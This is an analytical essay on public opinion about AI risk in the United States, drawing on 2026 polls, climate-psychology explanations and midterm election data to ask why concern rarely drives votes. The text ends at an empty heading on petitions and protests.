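# Why public belief in AI risk may fail to produce political action

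## What is the puzzle, and what would count as political action?

Most Americans say artificial intelligence worries them, but almost none say it decides their vote. In late September 2026, 64% of US adults told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). After the midterm elections of 3 November, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan ranked AI last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

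Psychologists have found a similar gap between belief and action on climate change, and they offer three explanations: the danger feels far away, people can worry about only so much at once, and they expect someone else to act. It is an open question whether any of these explains the politics of AI. Answering it requires defining "worried about AI" and "political action", because each can mean several things.

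### The danger, and how the public heard of it

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term covers both AI systems that humans lose control of and people who use AI to kill on a large scale. It excludes many of the concerns people may have in mind when they tell a pollster they worry about AI, such as jobs, electricity bills or a child's attachment to a chatbot.

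Specialists had argued about the danger for years before the wider public heard much of it. The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders of Meta did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to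 open up discussion.

Before the statement was published, 61% of Americans already thought that AI threatened humanity's future, according to a poll cited in its press release. In July 2023 YouGov put the statement's exact wording to 1,001 US voters, and 70% agreed with it; among Harvard undergraduates a year later the share was about 40%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Respondents can agree with such a statement without giving anything up or ranking AI above any other issue. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, regard the statement as the most successful attempt so far to win public attention for the danger. Yet they found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered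 AI-related suicides.

### From belief to law

Several things have to happen before a private belief that AI could kill everyone leads to a law that makes this less likely. Researchers measure each of them differently.

| Step | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Does this person think the danger is real? | Agreement with a statement, or an estimate of likelihood |
| Concern | How worried is this person about it? | A direct question, with answers from "very" to "not at all" |
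| Salience | How high does the issue rank against others? | A choice from a list, or an open question about the most important problem |
| Policy support | Does this person back a particular law or rule? | Agreement with a proposal that the pollster describes |
| Political behaviour | Has this person done something that costs time, money or a vote? | Votes, messages to officials, donations, protest turnout, signatures |
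| Official response | Do elites change their position or conduct? | Bills, speeches, roll calls, surveys of officials and their staff |
| Law | Does a binding rule pass? | The text of the law |

"Elites" are the people whose decisions shape policy directly: lawmakers, officials, campaign professionals and the heads of AI companies.

The steps tend to go together. *Credible Threat*, which compares how people judge climate change and pandemic coronavirus, found that people who perceived a greater threat were also more willing to support government spending on research to reduce it. But people can take one step without taking the ones before or after it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if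 these slowed development. At least 13% of adults must therefore support the standards without that level of concern about survival, so a large majority for regulation is weak evidence that people fear extinction.

AI falls short most visibly on salience, which Trippenbach and colleagues define as an issue's rank among the problems that the public considers important. In their 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The researchers argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions decide the outcome because no popular mandate binds them. A law can therefore still pass, but that depends on whether elites want one.

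Researchers can also study the official response on its own. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms; 93% included inflation and the cost of living, and 6% included AI or data centres. If staff misjudged voters' priorities, Congress might have ignored AI even if voters cared about it a great deal.

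Political behaviour means an act that takes time, effort or money, such as voting on an issue, contacting an official, donating, protesting or signing a petition. Answering a poll takes almost none of these, so it does not count, however strongly the respondent feels. The attitude-behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they believe or want and what they do.

Stated intentions count as attitudes, not political action. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI on six themes, four at a time, to learn which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. Campaigners can learn something about persuasion from this, but the researchers recorded which messages people chose, not whether they signed a petition.

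Votes count as political action, though it can be hard to tell what motivated them. In the same elections in which AI came last among voters' motives, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Mills reports. Critics complained about electricity bills and water use, while Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School argued that broader anxieties about AI also influenced how voters saw the data centres. These votes were aimed at the AI industry, but they count as action on catastrophic risk only if fear of catastrophe motivated some of the voters, and ballots don't record voters' reasons.

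### Why climate change is the usual comparison, and where it fits badly

Climate change is a slow danger, but like AI catastrophe it is global, the public knows about it mainly through experts, and people dispute how serious it is. It is also a standard example of a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if enough people act but each person does better by leaving it to others. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, problems that span territories and generations also overtax people's cognitive abilities, which may produce emotional detachment and then inaction. The comparison is also practical because psychologists have studied public opinion on climate change since the 1990s, while research on public opinion about AI catastrophe is much newer.

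The fit is worse on timing. Many people who warn of AI catastrophe expect it, if it comes, within years. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10% (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Climate change also already harms people, above all in poorer countries, while AI catastrophe has no victims anyone can photograph. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with nuclear war. When the film *The Day After* moved public opinion in 1983, its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people still remembered the Second World War.

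AI risk differs from climate change most in who causes the danger. All humans contribute to climate change, as *A question of morals* points out, and people in rich countries contribute most. A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, and three of their chief executives signed the 2023 statement. A government could do much to slow AI down by regulating a few firms, without anyone having to give up a car or a flight. People may plausibly fail to act on climate change because they are reluctant to change their own way of life, but that is unlikely to explain inaction on AI.

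### Three explanations, and what would count against them

Psychological distance is how far away a danger feels. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* lists its four dimensions as time, place, social group (whether the harm falls on people like oneself) and likelihood. The idea is part of the psychologists Trope and Liberman's construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, and that what they picture concretely is more likely to engage them. Climate researchers have long treated distance as one of the main barriers to action, as *Cognition in Climate Change* does, but the evidence is mixed. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* contrasts a recent review, which argues that the effect has been overestimated,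 with a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. In that study, making climate change feel closer did more than any of ten other interventions to strengthen belief that it threatens society, though belief is only a first step toward passing a law.

If distance holds back action on AI, people who think catastrophe is decades away or very unlikely should rank AI lower and act less than otherwise similar people who think it is near. Making the danger feel closer should then also increase the issue's salience and people's political action. Short timelines remove only part of the distance, since a person can accept that any catastrophe would come within ten years and still think it improbable. The explanation would be weakened if many people thought the danger both near and likely and did nothing, or if experiments made it feel closer but changed little else. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports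 something close to the second result on other subjects, including science funding. In two experiments, personalised scenarios that participants built with an AI system made distant policy risks feel closer than an expert-written account did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but attitudes shifted less reliably. The researchers suspected that closeness changes minds most where opinions are not yet settled. If so, it could have more effect on attitudes to AI, but they did not test this directly.

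The finite pool of worry, or worry budget, is the hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so that more worry about one danger means less about another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, trace it to the psychologist Elke Weber, who used it in the 1990s to explain why environmental concern rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to support the hypothesis, because doubts about climate change grew as the economy shrank, but the pandemic did not. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that their views on the seriousness of climate change had barely changed. Over roughly the same period, the share of UK tweets that mentioned climate fell by more than half, so attention fell while concern held roughly steady.

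A low rank for AI in polls doesn't show whether people have a worry budget, because any ranking puts some issues low. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in October 2026. If the worry-budget hypothesis is right, the same people should report less concern about AI when prices jump or a war begins, and more again once that worry passes, when pollsters ask them about AI directly. If their concern about AI holds steady or climbs while other worries grow, the hypothesis is wrong for AI, though people's attention could still be limited.

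Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's felt duty to act when many others could act. It contributes to the bystander effect, which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley first demonstrated in the laboratory in 1968. *Overcoming the Bystander Effect*, in American Scientist, traces their studies to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, notorious for the inaction of witnesses. *The Emergency of Climate Change* (Frantz and Mayer, 2009) treats global warming as an emergency whose bystanders can stop short of acting at several points. They may not notice it, see that it is an emergency, or feel responsible, or they may judge that acting would achieve too little or demand too much of them. A post on an LSE blog applies the same research to global warming and adds pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is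 wrong.

Other reasons for not acting can look like diffusion of responsibility. Someone who feels responsible but thinks writing to a senator is pointless lacks perceived efficacy, the belief that one's own or one's group's actions will make a difference. Someone who expects others to do the work anyway is responding to a collective action problem, and may still have a clear sense of duty. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to ask separately about duty, efficacy and the burden of acting.

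If diffusion of responsibility is at work on AI, we would expect worried people to say that others should deal with the danger, and those who say so to act less. Singling people out, for example as constituents of an undecided lawmaker, should make them more likely to act. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange describes wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. That alone isn't evidence of diffusion, because standards that bind companies need a government behind them. It would be evidence of diffusion if those respondents also left it to others to press the government. The explanation would be weaker if worried people accepted a personal duty and still did nothing, or if they acted more as they saw others joining in.

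### Is there a failure to explain?

The claim that public belief fails to produce political action is a hypothesis, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Opponents of data centres won nearly all the local votes on them, which does not look like apathy. Few voters in Buchanan's polling had voted on AI, but they still placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, thinks that AI is only beginning to drive elections.

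Lange reported in September that little federal action had followed calls from figures as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump. The public's psychology may not be the cause. Trump backed fast development, and the Republican-led House was in recess until November. Leading the Future, a political network with money from Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, had announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025 and was supporting candidates in both parties.

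## How worried are people about AI, and what do they say they want done?

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about AI, online and by telephone. It recruits its panel by random sampling, so its results are a better guide to the whole population than polls of people who sign up for online panels. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", by 76% to 54%, but about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

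It is harder to tell how many of these people fear a catastrophe. "Human control" could mean an off switch for a system that outsmarts its makers, or a doctor checking a diagnosis before treatment. Surveys that ask directly about extinction get quite different numbers.

### Worry about AI in general

Other polls in 2026 also found that most people think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" in February, although Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. The American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) also offered "not sure", and in its March survey of 6,594 people, 57% chose "too fast". An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% held this view, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

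How optimistic people seem about AI depends on the question. Blue Rose asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development, and they split almost evenly, 44% to 41%. The Economist/YouGov poll asked about AI's effects on society, and pessimists outnumbered optimists by two to one.

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest-running series, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. According to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the concerned share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since, but among adults under 30 it kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

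Much of this worry is about work. In the same Pew survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years and only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 adults in late winter and early summer of 2026. Their general views of AI also held steady, but their opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

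American figures are a poor guide to other countries. Pew asked its question in 24 other countries, and concern was lower in many of them than in the United States, where it was 50% in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

### Worry about catastrophe

Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned, 38% were not very or not at all concerned, and 18% were not sure. Respondents also rated a random selection of other possible results of AI, and 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. Respondents were more than three times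 as likely to be very concerned about deepfakes as about extinction. The high level of concern about oversight suggests that many people who want human control of AI are thinking of everyday decisions.

Poll results on extinction risk can depend heavily on the wording of the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether future AI *could threaten* human survival, and 73% said they were concerned. YouGov, which began interviewing the day after that poll came out, asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race, and its total was 28 points lower, at 45%. People can reasonably worry that something could threaten them without expecting it to kill everyone. The two firms also sample differently, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

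Fewer people say that extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The earliest detailed measurements come from a poll of 2,444 American adults that the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) ran in April of that year. Its researchers suspected that people who told YouGov they were "concerned" about extinction might mean that it was likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought made them anxious. To separate worry from belief, they asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than one in ten worried a lot or more.

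Rethink Priorities asked separately how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a given period. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Yet in another Rethink Priorities poll that year, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. These answers are compatible, since people can want to prevent a disaster they think unlikely without worrying much about it.

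The Rethink data also show that general worry about AI is different from belief in extinction. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it, and this expectation predicted worry better than belief in extinction did. The two also vary differently with age. In Pew's 2023 survey, 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of adults under 30. But in the Rethink poll, older people were less likely than younger people to think extinction from AI at all likely.

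Three series allow a comparison between 2023 and 2026.

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 37% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 45% |

On the last two measures, worry fell and then returned to about where it had been in 2023. Concern about extinction was lowest at the end of 2024, at 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found the share rising again the following year. Americans are more worried about extinction than they were in 2025. But there is no good evidence that they are more worried than in the spring of 2023, before the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement, even though AI has become far more capable since then.

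The trend in Rethink's other measures is less clear. Gallup and YouGov ask about harm and concern rather than how much people worry from day to day. The closest measure is in YouGov's April 2026 survey, where 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared" from a list of feelings. The 27% in Jain's poll doesn't mean that belief in extinction has tripled since Rethink found 9%, because Rethink's question had a ten-year limit, and removing the limit produces a much higher figure. When YouGov asked about extinction from AI in the spring of 2023 without giving a date, 44% called it very or somewhat likely.

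### What people say they want done

In YouGov's April survey, 75% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted "much" more, while 4% wanted less. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported making companies publish their safety-test results and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Only 9% thought that regulations drafted by the industry would mainly protect the public.

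Pollsters have also tested much stronger measures against superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked about a pause. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) asked when, if ever, companies should build such systems. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked likely voters about a statement on control. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced development until a new regulator had set rules (results reported by Common Dreams). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) includes a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette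 about companies building superintelligence.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is safe and controllable |
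| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| Data for Progress in Common Dreams, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% for, 25% against |
| Bryson Gillette in Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligence | 58% opposed |

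Some of these pollsters have a stake in the results, such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to steer AI away from large-scale risks. Still, five organisations asked different questions and all found majorities for restriction, and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill although two progressives wrote it. Fewer people support restriction strongly. In Verasight's 2025 poll, 67% favoured a pause, including 31% who favoured it only "somewhat".

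### Who supports slowing or banning AI

The best evidence on why people support such measures comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues used it in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) to test whether perceived risk and trust predict support for regulation. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

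The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. They measured support for two kinds of policy in the same way. The milder kind was slowing AI down through public campaigns and regulation, and the stronger was banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and the development of sentient AI.

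Demographic facts such as age, sex, income and politics explained only 6 to 8% of the differences in support between people. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI systems to the analysis raised this to between 20 and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. Among otherwise similar people, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher in support for bans. People who trusted AI systems more supported both policies less, by 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. People who trusted AI companies more supported slowing AI less, by 0.14, but showed no clear difference in support for bans once the researchers accounted for perceived risk.

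When the researchers compared people with equal trust in AI companies, trust in government raised support slightly, by 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans. Without that adjustment, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, which makes them less keen on regulation. The two tendencies roughly cancel out. The positive effect of trust in government may matter now that so many Americans trust neither party on AI, although trusting a party is different from trusting government to regulate.

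Fear of extinction doesn't seem to explain most of the support for bans. On average, respondents leaned towards a ban on AI smarter than humans (4.66, where 4 is neutral) but not towards the belief that AI would probably wipe out humanity (3.86). The extinction statement scored lowest of the four risk statements, while harm to future generations scored 5.07.

The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show that perceived risk causes support for policies. People who already dislike AI may both rate it as dangerous and want to ban it. And since respondents rated risks and policies on the same agreement scale, some of the link could come from people who agree with whatever they read.

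### Why agreement overstates commitment

Some people tend to agree with a survey statement regardless of what it says, which researchers call yes-saying. The highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's poll, between 82% and 86%, all came from questions that asked people to agree or disagree with a statement and gave no opposing argument. One statement combined two claims, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A voter who doubted the danger but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no good way to answer.

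The AIMS survey allows a rough estimate of how much yes-saying matters, because respondents rated both their support for and their opposition to regulation that slows AI down. Support averaged 4.90 on a seven-point scale. If answers had been consistent, opposition would have averaged 3.10, but it averaged 3.40. Split across the two questions, that 0.30-point gap implies that yes-saying raised the average answer to each by about 0.15 points. That is far too little to create a majority for regulation, though it could inflate the most lopsided results.

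The alternatives a poll offers matter much more. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters twice about a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research had proved such systems safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation at all by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban fell by two thirds, to 21%, and 66% chose the standards. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for prohibition. This makes the support for the Sanders–Casar bill hard to interpret, because Data for Progress reported only support and opposition. Some of the 68% might have preferred compulsory testing if the pollster had offered it.

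Most questions also leave out a policy's drawbacks. Some pollsters mention that rules might slow AI down, and this doesn't always reduce support. Quinnipiac's question included that condition, and 86% still backed independent safety standards. *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People*, from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, cites a Gallup finding that 80% wanted the government to put safety first even if AI developed more slowly. In the group's own poll, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". These were different policies, so the possible slowdown may not explain the lower figure.

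Slower development is a weak test of support for regulation, because the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast would see it as a benefit. A harder test would name something people would miss, such as cheaper services, local investment or earlier medical treatments, or would warn that China might get ahead. The AI Policy Institute came closest to this when it asked about shared safety standards with other countries. It told voters that opponents feared the standards would slow American progress while China carried on without restrictions, and 55% were in favour and 26% against. That is a clear majority, but well below the 82% who agreed that companies should show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. The argument about China may not have caused the whole difference, since voters could also object to giving foreign governments influence over American companies.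 In 2024, TIME reported on an earlier poll in which most voters doubted that the United States should race ahead without rules to compete with China.

Adding an opposing argument has made less difference to support for a pause. In April 2023 YouGov tested three wordings of a question about an open letter in which technology leaders called for a six-month pause on large AI systems. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and was 60% for the version that included the opposing argument. Rethink Priorities found 51% support using a more neutral version, which mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and gave the view of others who disagreed. Its researchers thought the neutral wording might explain the lower figure. YouGov's results suggest that the opposing argument had little effect, so the difference may come from leaving out the number of signatories or from how Rethink Priorities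 recruited its respondents.

People answering a poll about one policy also don't have to weigh it against everything else they want from government. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Finally, many people may have given these policies little thought before a pollster called. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that its questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. One sign of this is that answers change a lot with the form of the question. In April 2026 YouGov asked whether people would support the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, and 31% said yes, 40% said no and 30% were not sure. Two months later the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters three positions, including that states could regulate until Congress acted. Only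 16% chose to stop states from regulating, and 14% were not sure. Likely voters follow politics more closely than the average citizen, which may explain some of the difference, but the middle option probably explains more. Most respondents to an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo thought that AI would one day destroy humanity, Android Central (2025) reported, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true if people used a weaker AI as a weapon to kill everyone, but it seems unlikely that so many respondents had that in mind.

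Opinions on some AI rules do seem settled. The University of Maryland found 80% support for compulsory labels on deepfakes, with a gap of only two points between Republicans and Democrats and little change since 2024. If people were making up answers on the spot, the results would vary more. But opinions about banning superintelligence may be less firm because, unlike deepfakes, it is not something anyone has seen yet.

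## Do people who worry about AI act or vote on it?

Climate research offers a benchmark for how closely belief and action go together. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries and concluded that belief in climate change has only a small to moderate effect on people's willingness to act in climate-friendly ways.

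Researchers usually express the link between belief and action as a correlation, where 0 means that belief doesn't help predict action and 1 means that it predicts action perfectly. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is moderate. Suppose researchers split a population in half by strength of belief, and again by how much people act. If both traits follow a bell curve, the share of firmer believers in the more active half would be 50% with no correlation, about 53% with a correlation of 0.1, and about 60% with 0.3.

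A correlation between worry about AI and political action shows whether people who worry more also act more, but not how many people act. There would be no correlation if everyone wrote to their senator, or if nobody did. Most studies in this field also rely on self-reports, and people tend to overstate conduct they are proud of.

The climate benchmark may overstate how often people who worry about AI will vote on it. Hornsey and colleagues found that values and political orientation predicted belief in climate change better than education or experience of extreme weather. Americans who worry about the climate are therefore more likely to be Democrats already, and can act on that worry by voting as usual. Worry about AI is spread more evenly between the parties, so many worried people would have to abandon their preferred party to vote on it.

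### How many people voted on AI in November 2026?

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in the midterms range from under 0.5% to 56%. Four days before the election, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reviewed the polls cited by industry-backed groups, which argued that AI wouldn't shift votes, and by safety groups, which insisted that it would. They concluded that the truth was somewhere in between. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported further polls, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, gave the exit-poll figure.

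| Pollster and date | How people answered | What they were judging | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published 23 October | In their own words | Most important issue in deciding their vote: AI or data centres | Under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Cygnal, after the election | One answer, apparently from a list | What drove their vote: AI | 1% | Mills |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | One answer | Most important problem facing the US: AI | 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
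| NBC News, October | One answer | Most important issue facing the country: AI data centres | 3% | Reason |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | A rating of importance | Data-centre construction "extremely important" to their vote for Congress | 30% | EconoTimes |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Several issues allowed | Among the most important issues in their vote: AI | 35% | EconoTimes |
| NBC News exit poll, 3 November | A rating of importance | A crucial or major factor in their vote: AI data centres | 56% | Gage |

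The lowest figure comes from an open-ended question, where people had to think of AI themselves and put it ahead of every other issue. Nearly every issue gets a small share of the answers to such questions. The economy came first in the Times/Siena poll with only 22%, and AI tied for 19th. In a separate Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI was still below 1% but ranked above crime, gun policy and racism. Almost nobody was voting mainly on AI, but the same was true of several issues that politicians take seriously.

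Listing an issue as a survey answer makes people more likely to pick it even if it was not on their minds, and leaving it off makes them less likely to. In July 2026 Ipsos (2026) asked 1,248 adults, "In your opinion, what is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" AI was not among the reported answers, so anyone who thought of it was presumably counted in the 9% who chose "other". The results Ipsos (2026) published in August had no separate entry for AI either. We therefore can't tell from the 3% in October how fast concern grew over the summer.

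Asking about the country's problems is also different from asking what decides a vote. In the August poll, 22% of registered voters called the economy, unemployment and jobs the country's most important problem. A week later, Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026) reported that 47% of registered voters considered the cost of living the single most important factor in their midterm vote. Both questions allowed only one answer. The higher figure doesn't mean economic worry doubled in a week, and the gap between 1% and 3% for AI deserves the same caution.

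AP-NORC's 35% is higher because respondents could name AI without giving up another issue. In the same poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the Iran war, so the average respondent named more than three of these five issues, including AI. More than a third of adults said AI mattered to their vote, about half as many as said so of health care.

People who rate an issue don't have to choose between issues. The 56% in the exit poll also combines voters who said "crucial" with those who said "major", and voters who said "major" could have had several major reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. The two results may not be independent, because American networks have long shared their exit polling. Knox (2026),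 in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reported that voters in NBC's exit poll were most concerned with economics.

It is also unclear what the 56% were rating. Gage describes the subject as "AI and data centers", but Reason and CBS News both write "AI data centers". Their version is probably right, since CBS was reporting its own exit poll. If so, the question was about data centers, and a voter could call those a major factor without being worried about AI.

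The same voter could have given every answer in the table. Suppose a voter's electricity bill has jumped and the voter blames a new data centre nearby. This voter would name the economy to the Times as the deciding issue and to Ipsos as the country's main problem. The voter might add AI when AP-NORC offered a longer list, and might call data centres a major factor outside the polling station. Reason makes a similar argument, noting that voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that Mills covered that voters felt the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control, and that they "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI".

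On this evidence, between roughly 0.5% and 3% of voters treated AI or data centres as their main issue, and perhaps a third to a half gave either some weight. The lower range better measures how many people would vote on AI even if it meant giving up something else they wanted. None of these questions was about catastrophic risk, so the share who voted mainly on that is probably smaller. Even in Jain's poll, most voters who thought extinction likely didn't put AI among their top two issues.

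### Could a worried voter have voted on it?

An issue can decide a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates. In July, Ipsos asked which party had the better plan or approach on several issues. On AI, 17% chose the Democrats, 18% chose the Republicans, and 52% didn't know. Only 25% didn't know on the environment and climate, and 21% on immigration. Even among Democrats and Republicans, 45% and 48% respectively couldn't choose a party on AI.

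Voters who disliked data centres had an easier choice because the parties differed on the issue. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. According to its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the average Republican scored 3.64 on data centres and the average Democrat 1.97, while the parties were close on the four other subjects, including safety. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points in a Hart Research exit poll publicised by the campaign group Climate Power. Climate Power has an interest in that result, but it fits Newsweek's ratings. Voters who feared losing control of AI could not rely on party labels in the same way and would have had to study individual candidates.

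Even a clear difference often didn't outweigh party loyalty. CBS News found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. The local ballot measures let them oppose data centres without voting against their party, and opposition won almost everywhere.

Poll answers also can't show how many votes changed. A lifelong Democrat who called data centres a crucial factor would have voted Democratic anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the issue became prominent, or compare districts where the candidates differed on it with similar districts where they didn't.

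### Petitions, protests, donations and boycotts

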